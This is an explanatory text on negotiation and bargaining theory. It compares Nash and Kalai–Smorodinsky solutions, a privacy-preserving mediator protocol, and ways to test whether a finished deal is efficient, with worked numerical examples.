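| Format and software | Worth to A | Worth to B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A's | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Both B's | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Both public | 3.9 | 3.9 | 15.21 |

There are now two Nash solutions, both lopsided, and the rule gives no reason to choose one over the other. The even deal's product is only 5% lower. If that deal were worth 4.1 to each firm, its product would be 16.81 and it would be the only solution. Small scoring errors can therefore switch the recommendation between very different deals. The result also depends on the reference deal. If each firm had an alternative worth 1, the product of the gains would be 7 for each lopsided deal and 8.41 for the even deal, so the even deal would be the solution.

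The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another rule, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get, and makes that fraction as large as possible. It picks the even deal in both examples, but it can be wasteful. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) describes a case in which utilities run from 0 to 1 and any outcome is possible as long as at least one party gets no more than a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.5, the Nash solutions are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is (0.5, 0.5). Moving from there to either Nash solution would double one party's utility without reducing the other's.

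### Filling a dent with a coin toss or a payment

If the firms toss a coin between (8, 2) and (2, 8), each gets 5 on average, which is better for both than a guaranteed 3.9. If utilities are measured in money, they can get the same result without a gamble by choosing A's system and having A pay B 3. When parties can pay each other freely, the dent no longer matters, because they can choose the deal with the highest joint value.

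Peitler objects to treating a coin toss as the best outcome. An arbitrator who follows standard expected utility theory values a toss at the average of the two deals, so the toss cannot be better than both. Peitler instead recommends scaling each party's utility from 0 for no agreement to 1 for its best deal, then choosing the deal with the highest sum. In the first example, each firm's own system scores 1.1 and the public system scores 1. This rule is also a weighted sum over the parties, so it excludes deals in a dent by design.

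Peitler suggests that people like coin tosses partly because they care about the procedure, need a way to break ties or worry that the arbitrator is biased. Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association, which states that it decides clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. But Peitler's argument is about an arbitrator who decides for everyone. When both parties must consent, each only needs to ask whether it prefers the toss to the deal it would otherwise sign.

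Sometimes neither remedy is available. The loser of a toss may refuse to carry out the result, and a public body may be unable to justify deciding by chance. A cautious party may prefer a certain 3.9 to an even chance of 8 or 2. Payments are impossible if the party that should pay has no cash, or if the rules forbid them, as they might between departments of one organisation. The parties then have to choose one of the deals without a toss or a payment.

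### The Secure and Fair Mediator Protocol

Fujita, Ito and Klein (2010), writing about automated negotiation in *A Secure and Fair Protocol*, point out that nonlinear utilities can produce several Nash solutions, all of which may be worse than another deal in joint value and fairness. Fujita adds that with linear utilities, the Nash solution is provably fair and has the highest joint value. This claim is too strong. If a pie is worth 10 to one party and 1 to the other, the Nash solution splits it equally, for a joint value of 5.5, although giving it all to the first party would yield 10.

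Their Secure and Fair Mediator Protocol has two steps:

1. An optimization program searches for the Pareto-efficient deals while the parties keep their utilities secret.
2. From the deals it finds, the protocol selects the one that divides the total utility most equally.

The secrecy comes from a technique for adding up numbers without revealing them. In a simple version, suppose A values a deal at 7 and B values it at 5. A splits its 7 into random parts, such as 12 and −5, and B splits its 5 into −3 and 8. One mediator receives 12 and −3, which add up to 9, and another receives −5 and 8, which add up to 3. Adding the two sums gives the correct total of 12, but neither mediator knows what the deal is worth to either party. If the mediators shared the parts they received, they could work out both values.

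In both versions of the file-format example, the second step would select the public system. But this step can also lead to a poor choice. If the efficient deals are worth (4, 4) and (9, 3.9), choosing the more equal one gives B an extra 0.1 but leaves A worse off by 5. The other deal has the higher Nash product, 35.1 compared with 16. Measuring equality, like measuring joint value, requires a common unit of utility.

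Secrecy does not stop the parties from misreporting their values. Suppose the efficient deals are worth (8, 6), (7, 7) and (6, 8), with A's value first. The protocol should choose (7, 7), but if A reports half its true values, the deals appear to be worth (4, 6), (3.5, 7) and (3, 8). The protocol then chooses the first deal, and A gets 8 instead of 7.

In simulations, Fujita and colleagues found that the protocol reached deals that maximized both fairness and joint value. It also found better deals than earlier protocols for nonlinear utilities and handled larger problems better. The first result must depend partly on the test problems, because fairness and joint value can conflict. In the first file-format example, the most equal deal has a joint value of 10 and the others have 11. The protocol can only select a deal that its first step has found, so its results also depend on how thorough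 that search is.

### Checking a finished deal

Confirming that a deal is the best possible can be as hard as finding it. Ramezani and Endriss show in *Nash Social Welfare in Multiagent Resource Allocation* that finding the deal with the highest Nash product is NP-hard for several ways of describing preferences. Most practical checks can therefore reveal a fault in a deal but cannot prove that it has none.

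The quickest check is to try changing issues one at a time and then changing linked issues together. For example, no single change improves a draft with neither the machine nor the training, but adding both does. With 20 issues, four options each and 20 linked pairs, there are 60 single changes and 180 changes to both issues in a pair, so software can try all 240 almost instantly. If any of them makes both parties better off, the deal was inefficient. If none does, a better deal could still exist, because this check can miss a set of three items that is worthless unless complete, or a link that nobody recorded.

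Another check is to restart the search from other deals, such as each party's ideal deal and several random ones. A better result shows that the original search stopped at a local peak. But many searches can end at the same deal and still miss a better one. Suppose ten items cost 2 each and are worth 30 as a complete set, but nothing otherwise. A search that always makes the most valuable single change finds the full set only if it starts with at least nine of the items, as 11 of the 1,024 possible starting deals do. With 20 random starts, there is an 81% chance that every search will end with no purchase, although the full set has a joint value of 10.

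An upper bound on joint value can provide actual proof. The parties divide the joint value into parts, find the highest value of each part separately and add up the results. No deal can be worth more than this total, because a real deal has to settle any shared issue the same way in every part. In the four-item utility-graph example, where each item costs the seller 2, the joint value is

5x₁ + 3x₂ − 5x₁x₂ − 2x₃ + 4x₂x₃ − 2x₄ + 4x₂x₄

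where each x is 1 if the deal includes the item and 0 if not. The table shows two ways to divide the 3x₂ term among the three linked pairs.

| Part | All of 3x₂ in the first part | 3x₂ divided as 5x₂ − x₂ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Items 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Items 2 and 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Upper bound | 9 | 7 |

Items 2, 3 and 4 have a joint value of 7. The bound of 9 shows that this is at least 7/9, or about 78%, of the maximum, and the tighter bound of 7 proves it is the maximum. A gap between a deal and the bound may mean the deal is poor or the bound is too loose. The calculation depends on an accurate model and a common unit, and it does not show whether the parties have divided the gain fairly.

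The tests of mediated search measured deals against the best result from an annealing program. The program may have missed a better deal, so a protocol that reached 95% of that result could be more than 5% below the true maximum.

Finally, the parties can hold a voluntary improvement round after they agree, as Raiffa proposed in *Post-settlement settlements*. In *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, Weiss explains that the parties pause before carrying out the agreement and ask each other whether they can improve it. The signed deal becomes the new reference deal and should stay in force unless everyone prefers a replacement, so nobody risks losing what they have already gained.

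Suppose a company has agreed to buy the first backup service, worth 6 to it, for 4.5. The service costs the seller 3, so each side gains 1.5. If the second service does the same job and costs the seller 2, the two sides can switch to it at a price of 4, and each gains 2. Both may have avoided suggesting this during the original talks for fear of weakening their positions.

If both sides accept a change in an improvement round, the signed deal was inefficient, provided they understand their own interests. If they find no change they both accept, the deal may be efficient, or the parties may be tired, secretive or reluctant to reopen a settled agreement. The round also cannot correct a lopsided deal that is already efficient. If the firms in the first example have agreed to use A's system, worth 10 to A and 1 to B, A will refuse to replace it with the public one. And if the parties expect an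 improvement round, they may hold back good proposals during the main talks to bargain over later.
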